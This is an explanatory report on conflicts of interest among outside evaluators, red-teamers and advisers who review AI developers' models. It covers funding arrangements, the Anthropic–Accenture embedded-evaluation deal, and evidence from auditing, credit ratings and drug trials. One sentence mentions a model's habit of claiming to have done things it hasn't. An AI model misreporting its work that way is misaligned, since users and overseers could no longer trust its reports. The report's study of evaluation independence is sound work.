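# Conflicts of interest among the outside experts and partners of AI developers

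## Outside experts in AI development and the idea of a conflict of interest

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test their models before release and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. They also bring in outsiders. Research groups measure what a new model can do, specialists try to make it misbehave, academics sit on advisory councils, and civic organisations supply facts about elections. Many of these outsiders depend in some way on the developer whose product they judge or support. The developer may pay them, give them access that few others have, or have picked them from many candidates.

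Ties like these create what doctors, lawyers and accountants call a conflict of interest. Drug companies pay physicians who study their drugs, and listed companies pay the auditors who check their books. Both professions have spent decades writing rules about these conflicts. Outside review of AI models is only a few years old and has few rules of its own, so most of the useful concepts come from medicine and auditing.

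### Four roles for outsiders

An evaluator measures a model's capabilities or checks its safeguards, usually before release. One example is METR, a research organisation that studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI reported working with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on its o3 model. The company gave outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch, and described their work as an extra layer of validation for key risks. Elsewhere OpenAI says that such assessors also protect against self-confirmation, the tendency of a team checking its own work to find what it expected.

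A red-teamer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. OpenAI has a Red Teaming Network, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a community of individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations who look for risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and society at large. Anthropic runs a related exercise called policy vulnerability testing, in which outside specialists probe a model in depth on one subject. For elections, Anthropic worked with researchers such as Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Specialists in election falsehoods will think of questions that a software engineer would miss.

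Standing advisers give opinions over months or years and don't have to test anything. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers, mostly from psychology and psychiatry, who advise the company on how ChatGPT should treat teenagers and people in distress. OpenAI had consulted several members informally before it set up the council, and their comments shaped the wording of the message that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in trouble. OpenAI still makes the final decisions, and wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that in January 2026 the members unanimously opposed the company's plan for an "Adult Mode" in ChatGPT.

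A civic partner gives a developer information and the use of a trusted name. Democracy Works, an American non-profit, runs a voter-information service called TurboVote. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) set out a plan to show a banner pointing to TurboVote, which the company calls nonpartisan, to users who ask about registration or polling places. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT uses data from the same organisation. Both developers need the help because a model is trained on a fixed body of text, which won't include a deadline that a county changed last week.

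All of these people supply both expertise and credibility, and most of the trouble comes from confusing the two. If a developer put a biologist on its staff, it would still have her knowledge of pathogens, but her public statements that the model is safe would lose most of their value. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, comes close to making this distinction in its guidance on outside assessment. It lists "confirmation" (checking whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions), "robustness" (testing the same claims by other methods) and "supplementation" (adding skills or staff that the developer lacks). The Forum concedes that supplementation has less to do with evaluating claims about safety. A paid specialist who helps to design an internal test is doing ordinary contract work, and her independence matters little unless the developer cites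 her involvement as a reason for other people to trust the result.

Nobody has a settled way to tell which outsiders deserve that trust. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, said that the number of evaluators was growing but that no clear framework showed which of them were trustworthy, and in what areas (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

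### What counts as a conflict of interest

In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, published a report on physicians and researchers with ties to industry. Its conceptual chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary interest.

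The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve. For a physician it is the patient's welfare, and for a researcher it is the integrity of the research. For someone who evaluates an AI model, it is presumably an accurate finding about the model, reported to the people who will rely on it.

A secondary interest is anything else the professional might want out of the situation. The committee's examples include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students or colleagues. None of these is shameful, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Conflict rules concentrate on money partly for convenience. The committee acknowledges that money isn't necessarily more corrupting than ambition, but that it is easier to count and so easier to regulate fairly.

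A conflict of interest is the risk that a secondary interest will influence someone's judgement, so it exists as soon as the circumstances create that risk, whether or not the judgement changes. A reviewer who is told she has a conflict of interest tends to hear an accusation and reply that no fee would ever sway her. She may be right, but she still has the conflict, because the term describes her situation rather than her character.

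She might also answer that people should judge the work and ignore the funding. The committee replies that most readers of a technical finding can't judge whether it is valid, and those who can may do so only after the harm has happened. Many professional judgements are close calls, with good reasons on either side, so much depends on whether one trusts the person who made them. The committee adds that outsiders can't reliably work out someone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. These points apply fairly well to AI evaluation. Few people can repeat a test of whether a model would help to build a weapon, and most of those who can already work for a developer or an evaluator.

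The committee also judges how severe a conflict is by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the amount of discretion the professional has. The committee is more concerned about a seat on a company's scientific advisory board, for instance, than about a single speaking fee, because the seat creates an ongoing relationship with the company. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people a bad decision would affect, and whether anyone independent checks the decision.

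The committee observes that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that evaluators of advanced AI models have no common technical standards to follow. An evaluator has discretion over which tasks to set, how hard to push the model, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. The same fee therefore probably creates a greater risk of influence in this work than in a field where standard methods settle most of those choices.

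Bias, a leaning in someone's judgement, is one of three ideas often confused with conflict of interest. A conflict may produce bias, but much bias has other origins. A researcher who has believed for years that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, may read ambiguous results to fit that belief even with no money or job at stake. *Independence*, a chapter of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, lists a "bias threat" from political, ideological or social convictions separately from a "self-interest threat" from financial and other interests.

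A conflict of interest is a risk, and it becomes corruption when someone trades a judgement for a benefit. The Institute of Medicine committee holds that once a gift has actually distorted a decision, the matter is no longer mainly a conflict of interest but misconduct, malpractice or a kickback, and calls for quite different procedures. An evaluator who merely holds a contract with a developer is not corrupt unless they do something like delete a bad result in return for it.

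Disagreement is the most innocent of the three. Two evaluators may interpret the same results differently, or the well-being council may oppose a product that OpenAI wants to sell, without a secondary interest on either side. A single person can also have two duties that conflict. For example, an evaluator who discovers that a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin has a duty to the public both to report her findings in full and to withhold the instructions. The committee calls this a conflict of obligation because both competing interests are primary.

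### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors address the same problem by defining what makes a reviewer independent. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out two requirements in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. An auditor must be independent "in fact", meaning objective and free of bias in her own mind. She must also be independent in appearance, and she fails this requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she could not judge impartially. Failing either requirement disqualifies her.

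For AI models, a reasonable and informed observer takes the place of the reasonable investor. A reviewer is independent in fact if her ties to the developer do not influence her judgement. She is independent in appearance if such an observer would see no ties likely to influence it.

The SEC requires both because it wants audits to be objective and wants investors to believe that they are, goals that it says overlap but are not identical. Nobody can directly observe an auditor's state of mind. If investors see her as the client's advocate, even an accurate audit does them little good, because they won't rely on it.

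The appearance test could allow any suspicion, however silly, to count against a reviewer. The SEC guards against this by asking what reasonable people with the full facts would conclude and disregarding passing impressions. The Institute of Medicine committee went further and rejected the phrase "perceived conflict of interest" altogether. It feared that the phrase would license vague charges from uninformed people and suggest that no real conflict exists until someone has actually given in to it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a serious conflict of interest is a real fact about someone's circumstances that defeats independence in appearance, whether or not the person is independent in fact.

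### Two invented cases

Suppose a small testing firm earns 60% of its income from one developer. The firm tests the developer's new model, finds that the model can guide a beginner through breaking into a hospital's computer network, and recommends a delay.

The firm seems independent in fact. Its finding went against the developer that pays it, which is decent evidence but not proof, since the firm may have seen three problems and reported only the one the developer already knew about. It isn't independent in appearance. GAO gives undue dependence on income from one audited body as an example of a self-interest threat, and a harsh report doesn't reduce that dependence. If the firm tests the next model the following year and finds it safe, an outsider can't tell whether the model improved or the firm was worried about losing its client. The fee therefore weakens the credibility of a favourable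 report, which the developer would like people to believe, much more than that of a harsh one.

A doctoral student who red-teams the same model without pay might hope to work for the developer when she graduates, and not have told anyone. It is hard to say whether she is independent in fact, possibly even for her, since the Institute of Medicine committee notes that influence can operate without a person being conscious of it. It is also unclear which way the hope of a job would bias her. A red-teamer impresses a future employer by finding flaws, so that hope might make her private report sharper but make her reluctant to criticise the company in public.

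An outside expert who hopes for a job at an AI developer may have a conflict of interest even if the developer has never paid her, because professional advancement is a secondary interest like any other. A check for payments alone would miss it. GAO's example of a self-interest threat is a member of the audit team who enters into employment negotiations with the audited body. Rules can catch negotiations, applications and offers, but they can't catch a hope she hasn't acted on, because it leaves no record.

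Advisers sometimes become employees. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names Sara Johansen of Stanford among the council's eight original members. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) shows that by August 2026 she was the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy, and OpenAI's page on the council no longer lists her. No evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected her advice, or that she had any such prospect while she gave it, and a company that likes an expert's advice has good reasons to hire her. But when an adviser is hired, outsiders can't tell whether the prospect of a job affected the advice.

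### What to ask about a review

Payment alone, then, is too narrow a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. An unpaid, honest evaluator would not be independent by this standard if the developer could cut off her access.

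In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find that developers now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and Chowdhury have a stake in this, since they work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could gain from a larger market for independent review. But their description fits what the developers report about their own arrangements.

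To judge how far to trust an outside review, a reader needs to know who pays the reviewer and whether the payment depends on the findings. The reader also needs to know about any other ties, such as shares, other contracts, friendships or the prospect of a job. It also matters who controls access to the model and who can delay or change what the reviewer publishes. These questions of control have become more pressing since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting evaluators work inside their companies. Finally, the reader needs to know who chose the reviewer, because a developer that pays a fair fee, has no other ties to the reviewer and never changes the text can still pick, from several honest candidates, the one whose methods it expects to find the fewest problems.

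## Payment by the company under review

A developer can reward an outside reviewer in several ways, which give the reviewer quite different reasons to please it.

A fee is a sum the two sides agree on in advance for a piece of work, and the developer owes it whatever the reviewer finds. A contingent payment depends on the findings. One example is a bonus for reporting no serious problems, which tempts the reviewer to overlook them. Another is a bounty for each flaw a red-teamer discovers, which tempts her to exaggerate. A grant supports an organisation's general work or one of its own projects, and the funder can decline to renew it without giving a reason.

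Developers also pay in kind, by giving reviewers free credits to use their models. These credits can be worth a lot, because developers normally charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and a test made up of many hours-long tasks uses a great many tokens. Credits spent on testing the model under review are part of the test, but credits that the reviewer may also spend on other research are closer to a grant.

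A reviewer who accepts no payment from developers needs donors, a government or some other business to live on.

### What named reviewers accept

METR does not charge developers, and its *Featured Research* states that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments. Its funding comes from donations, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models). It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", and because it uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, they are partly a gift by the distinction above.

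Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, has almost the opposite policy. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It turns down work whose pay depends on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Unlike a grant, which is a favour, a market-rate fee pays for a defined piece of work and leaves neither side indebted to the other.

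FAR.AI, a research non-profit, also charges developers but limits its dependence on them. *We are committed to transparency* sets market rates for commercial developers where practical and caps their share of FAR.AI's annual revenue at 10%. If every developer stopped paying it, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income, while the firm in the earlier example, which gets 60% of its income from one developer, would be in serious trouble. FAR.AI also promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from this work, so outsiders should be able to check the cap.

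Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 before release. In a fundraising appeal, it said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to grow this into a sustainable business. It said donations would let it serve the public when commercial incentives conflicted with doing so. Its customers include the EU's AI Office, and several developers use its software, but Transluce didn't say in the appeal how much of the 20% comes from developers.

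AVERI, a think tank that wants outside auditing of frontier AI to become universal, accepts credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists the AI Underwriting Company among the donors. Brundage expects insurers to help drive auditing, so a donor in the insurance business could gain if AVERI succeeds, even though AVERI takes no cash from developers.

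Less is public about the commercial firms. The consulting company Accenture, which bought the AI business Faculty, says Faculty has tested models for several leading developers. Faculty works for Anthropic on terms described below. Irregular, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts among the few specialised private evaluators, does not appear to publish its payment terms.

### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

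*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is a field-wide study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers started from 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks when they release it. They traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders.

A mapping of 519 evaluations found that 68% were internal, leaving roughly 165 that were not, or about two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some received funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

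An evaluator that works with several developers is hurt less by losing one, so some of this repetition may help evaluators stay independent. But it also means the methods of a few organisations and the priorities of a few funders shape much of what the public learns about these models from outsiders.

The mapping can count only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses confidential fees, so it probably understates how much developers pay. Developers also write the system cards, so the mapping would miss any outside test that a developer commissioned and then left out. It also cannot show whether the money changed any findings.

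### The repeat-business argument

People who distrust paid review mostly worry about the next contract. Their argument needs five premises:

1. The developer decides whether to hire an outside reviewer, and which one.
2. The reviewer wants the developer to hire it again.
3. The developer is more likely to rehire a reviewer whose findings suit it.
4. The reviewer has enough discretion to shade its findings without anyone noticing.
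5. The reviewer responds to this incentive, knowingly or not.

If all five hold, some findings will be more favorable to the developer than they should be. The prospect of another contract then works like a contingent payment, even though each contract has a fixed fee, and a policy like Apollo's against contingent pay can't remove that incentive.

Developers mostly choose their own reviewers, and legislation doesn't necessarily change this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance but lets them choose the auditor.

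Businesses normally want repeat clients. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper about companies that test language models with secret questions, raises this as a conflict of interest because the leading developers are also these companies' clients. Keeping the questions secret prevents models from seeing them in training, but it also makes the results hard for anyone else to check. That difficulty also supports the premise about discretion.

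Developers may not always prefer lenient reviewers. A company may want to hear about a flaw privately before its customers find it. Alarming findings can also be good publicity. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have been effective at using "somewhat scary capability results" to their own advantage, since a model that alarms people must at least be powerful. On this view, a reviewer who wants to please the developer might overstate what a model can do and be less critical of its safeguards. The argument about payment still holds if "lenient" means "convenient for the developer", but an alarming report did not necessarily go against the reviewer's interest.

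The last premise is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose ten evaluators are all honest but use methods of different strictness, and developers tend to rehire the less strict ones. After a few years, those evaluators will have most of the work, even though nobody has slanted their findings.

### When leniency pays

The usual reply is that reputation keeps reviewers honest. A reviewer sells credibility, and one scandal could cost it every client it has. Whether this works depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. In money terms, leniency pays when

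g × V > q × R

where g is the gain in the chance of rehire from being lenient, V is the value of the next contract to the reviewer, q is the added chance that someone exposes the leniency, and R is what the reviewer would lose in reputation if they did.

Suppose a small firm has found a serious problem. It has a 60% chance of another contract if it reports the problem plainly and an 85% chance if it plays the problem down, so g is 0.25. The next contract is worth $2 million. If the firm plays the problem down, there is a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost it $6 million in lost work. On average, leniency leaves the firm $200,000 better off, as the first row of the table shows. The other two rows change some of the numbers. All the numbers are invented.

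| Invented case | Expected gain (g × V) | Expected loss (q × R) | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, little outside checking | 0.25 × $2m = $0.5m | 0.05 × $6m = $0.3m | Yes |
| Same firm, and a second team often repeats its tests | 0.25 × $2m = $0.5m | 0.20 × $6m = $1.2m | No |
| Large firm with a very large contract | 0.25 × $40m = $10m | 0.05 × $100m = $5m | Yes |

The large firm has far more reputation to lose than the small one but still gains from leniency, because its contract is larger relative to its reputation. The ratio of V to R is the chance of exposure above which a firm loses by being lenient. For the small firm, that is about 8% (0.5 divided by 6).

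In AI evaluation, the chance that a poor review will be exposed probably varies a great deal with the subject, and reputation seems weakest as a safeguard where the stakes are highest. When a reviewer overlooks a model's habit of claiming to have done things it hasn't, users will run into it within days. But if a reviewer doesn't try very hard to get help with a biological weapon out of a model, perhaps nobody will ever know. Few people can repeat the test, the developer may replace the model within months, and even after a disaster the reviewer could say that it had made an honest mistake.

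The size of R depends on whose good opinion the reviewer needs. If governments, insurers or business customers insist on a credible report, a developer has reason to hire a reviewer known to be strict, and a reviewer caught being lenient loses its customers. If developers are the only customers who matter, a reputation for leniency might even bring in work. The reputation objection is therefore good when someone other than the developer acts on the reports, but rather weak when the reports mainly serve to make a system card look better.

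The inequality describes an incentive but can't predict what a particular reviewer will do, since many people tell the truth even when it hurts their own interests. How reviewers behave under such incentives has to be learned from evidence, most of which comes from older fields such as auditing and drug research.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest test so far began on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture would place embedded evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work covers red-teaming, safeguard testing and alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

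Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic gave the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason, and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". A pooled fund would collect money from several developers and distribute it to reviewers through an administrator that the developers don't control. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already taken this position on funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Until such funds exist, Anthropic intends to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements. In September it was talking to METR and others about pilots that those organizations would fund themselves.

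Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) put the tension between the payment and the principle in her headline, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two positions are consistent if direct payment is temporary, but Anthropic gave no end date, and both companies are planning five years ahead. A developer that has a working arrangement with a reviewer it chose will have less reason to push for a fund that would take that choice away.

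Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over those five years. Anthropic says the money will go to "building capacity in this area", while Accenture, in its press release, refers more broadly to investment in AI safety. This money is not the contract fee, which the companies don't appear to have published, so V in the inequality is unknown.

For Accenture as a whole, the fee is probably small next to R. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion and far too little for the company to depend on. Accenture also has about 9,000 clients, including governments, that might react badly to a scandal. These figures make the reputation objection look fairly strong.

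It looks weaker for those closer to the work, since Faculty's people surely have much more riding on this contract than Accenture's shareholders do. Accenture also has to earn back the $1 billion it is investing, and its most likely customers are developers. The agreement is non-exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture will work with other developers in similar roles. Those developers will see how it treats Anthropic before they hire it. V therefore includes this future business as well as Accenture's existing commercial partnership with Anthropic.

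Embedded evaluators see things that no outsider can check, which lowers the chance of exposure. But a second evaluator inside the same company, paid from another source, would raise it, because Accenture would have to expect somebody to compare the two reports. This is an advantage of Anthropic's plan to mix funding arrangements, provided that the evaluators look at the same things and can say publicly when they disagree.

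On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions was that evaluators accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, but they did not ask evaluators to refuse fees. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture has suggested that the payment depends on results, so the fee seems to meet this condition, though the prospect of renewal could still influence the evaluators.

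### The case for letting developers pay

Anthropic's appeal to urgency is a serious argument. New models arrive every few months, and a pooled fund needs an administrator, rules and the agreement of competitors, whereas a developer can sign a contract with an evaluator within a week. If the choice for the next two years is between evaluators paid by developers and almost no evaluators, the paid ones could find many real problems even if their reports are a little too favorable.

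Auditors are also in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a field of a few private evaluators and government agencies that mostly test models' capabilities. It calls for audits of every frontier developer that cover the whole company, including its security and governance. On-site inspectors are normal in nuclear power, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, but stationing skilled people inside several companies all year is expensive. Developers have the money for this, while donors have so far supported something much smaller. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient", even though it argues against financial dependence on developers.

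There is also a moral argument that a developer should pay for the checking, since it creates the risk and collects the revenue. When a charity tests a commercial model for free, its donors are paying for a rich company's quality control. FAR.AI says it charges to "avoid subsidizing private actors". Apollo says evaluation should grow into an established industry in which people are paid fairly for their work, at least until a better mechanism is ready.

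These are good reasons for developers to fund reviews, but weaker reasons for them to pay reviewers they have picked themselves. A levy or pooled fund would also put the cost on the companies that create the risk. Only speed favours direct payment in particular, and that reason gets weaker each year that nobody sets up a levy or fund.

### METR's refusal and its reliance on donors

In a fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes explained why METR refuses payment from developers. She wrote that part of its job is to assess independently the arguments developers make for the safety of their models. A developer's safety case is advocacy, and a critic paid by the developer is in an awkward position even if she is scrupulous. Refusing the money matters most when METR agrees with the developer, because readers can then rule out the fee as the reason for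 its agreement.

Independent funding also lets METR choose what to assess. Its list of assessments up to September 2026 includes three that probably no developer would have paid for. They cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR did them without any company's involvement.

The policy makes hiring harder. METR assesses increasingly complicated arguments, so it needs researchers who could otherwise work for developers, and it has to compete with what developers pay. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited hiring to some degree. That limit may have eased since, because METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators could expect to raise as much, so METR's success doesn't show that the whole field could follow the same policy.

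Donors can also influence evaluators. Many people who fund research on AI catastrophes already believe that the danger is serious, so an evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about might struggle to raise more money. The repeat-business inequality applies here too, but the hope of another grant creates pressure toward alarm instead of leniency. METR has some protection because its supporters are varied, including large American foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. But its list of supporters gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether METR depends on one donor for much of its money.

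METR has tightened its rules on donations. When Barnes wrote her post, it accepted donations from individual employees of developers, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

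METR depends on developers for access to their models, whoever its donors are. Barnes admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing the free access that several developers provided even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. Of the 22 assessments on METR's list, 19 involved the developer, and the other three covered models that their developers had released for anyone to download. METR needs the developer's cooperation each time it studies a closed model before release. A developer that disliked a report could therefore deny METR access to its next model, even though it pays METR no fee.

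## What studies of auditors, rating agencies and drug trials found about payment

If the repeat-business argument is right, a reviewer will be too lenient towards a company that chooses and pays it. Economists and medical researchers have tested this kind of prediction in fields with far more reviews to study than AI has. The clearest evidence comes from pollution auditors in India, because researchers could compare the auditors' reports with measurements other engineers took at the same plants.

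### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor that files false reports.

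Before running the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) talked to the regulator, auditors and plants, who all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken.

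Working with the regulator, the economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a randomly chosen half of them to a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
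3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

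The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of those plants, which allowed a direct comparison of the two systems.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in boiler smoke. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

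| Measure | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported a pass than back-checks did, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false passes, though some auditors still understated pollution. It also reduced pollution itself. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The share of readings within the legal limits hardly moved, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity,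 for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The estimated average fall depends partly on a few plants with very high readings, and it dropped to 0.11 when the economists capped the top 1% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported passes 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants, so the reform probably did more than attract more honest auditors. The firms evidently could take accurate readings and did so when they had a financial reason to.

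The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The evidence on single parts is suggestive but not experimental. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate, even at plants that still chose and paid them. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't show that a pooled fund alone would make AI evaluators stricter.

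A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the cleaner air and water at $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and the economists concede that the back-checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Under the "issuer-pays" model, a company that sells bonds pays the agency that rates them. This model became notorious after 2008, when many highly rated securities built from American home loans turned out to be very risky. Moody's employees testified to Congress that the company had pushed them to pursue revenue and market share after it went public.

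The crisis is weaker evidence about payment than it first appears. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970, so the fee alone can't explain why its ratings went so badly wrong more than thirty years later. The securities were also new and complicated, so an agency might have misjudged them no matter who paid it.

A change at Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's main rival, isolates the effect of the fee much better. S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it began to charge issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because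 it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

In a 2011 summary of their study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, roughly as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would probably bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern is hard to explain unless the fees influenced the ratings.

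The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, and the switch might have corrected that. Mählmann's *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011) makes this explanation less likely, at least for long-standing clients. Mählmann found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these firms' bonds, so they seem to have trusted the ratings less. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are securities made by pooling debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

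The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment, and concludes that it gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than investor payment or government-sponsored ratings. Its main evidence is that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed. But this only shows that the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order. If every rating had been two steps too high, the order would have been just as accurate, and an investor who relied on a top rating would still have lost money.

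The defence's argument about the alternatives is stronger, because investors have interests of their own. Regulations often make it costly to hold bonds with poor ratings, so an investor who wants the high return on a risky bond also wants it to have a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. AI evaluation could have the same problem if customers paid for it. A bank that had already built its services on a model would probably prefer to hear that the model is safe.

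### Company-funded drug trials

Medical researchers have studied the influence of funding for longer than anyone else. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of studies on the subject published since the mid-1990s. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those that had other sponsors.

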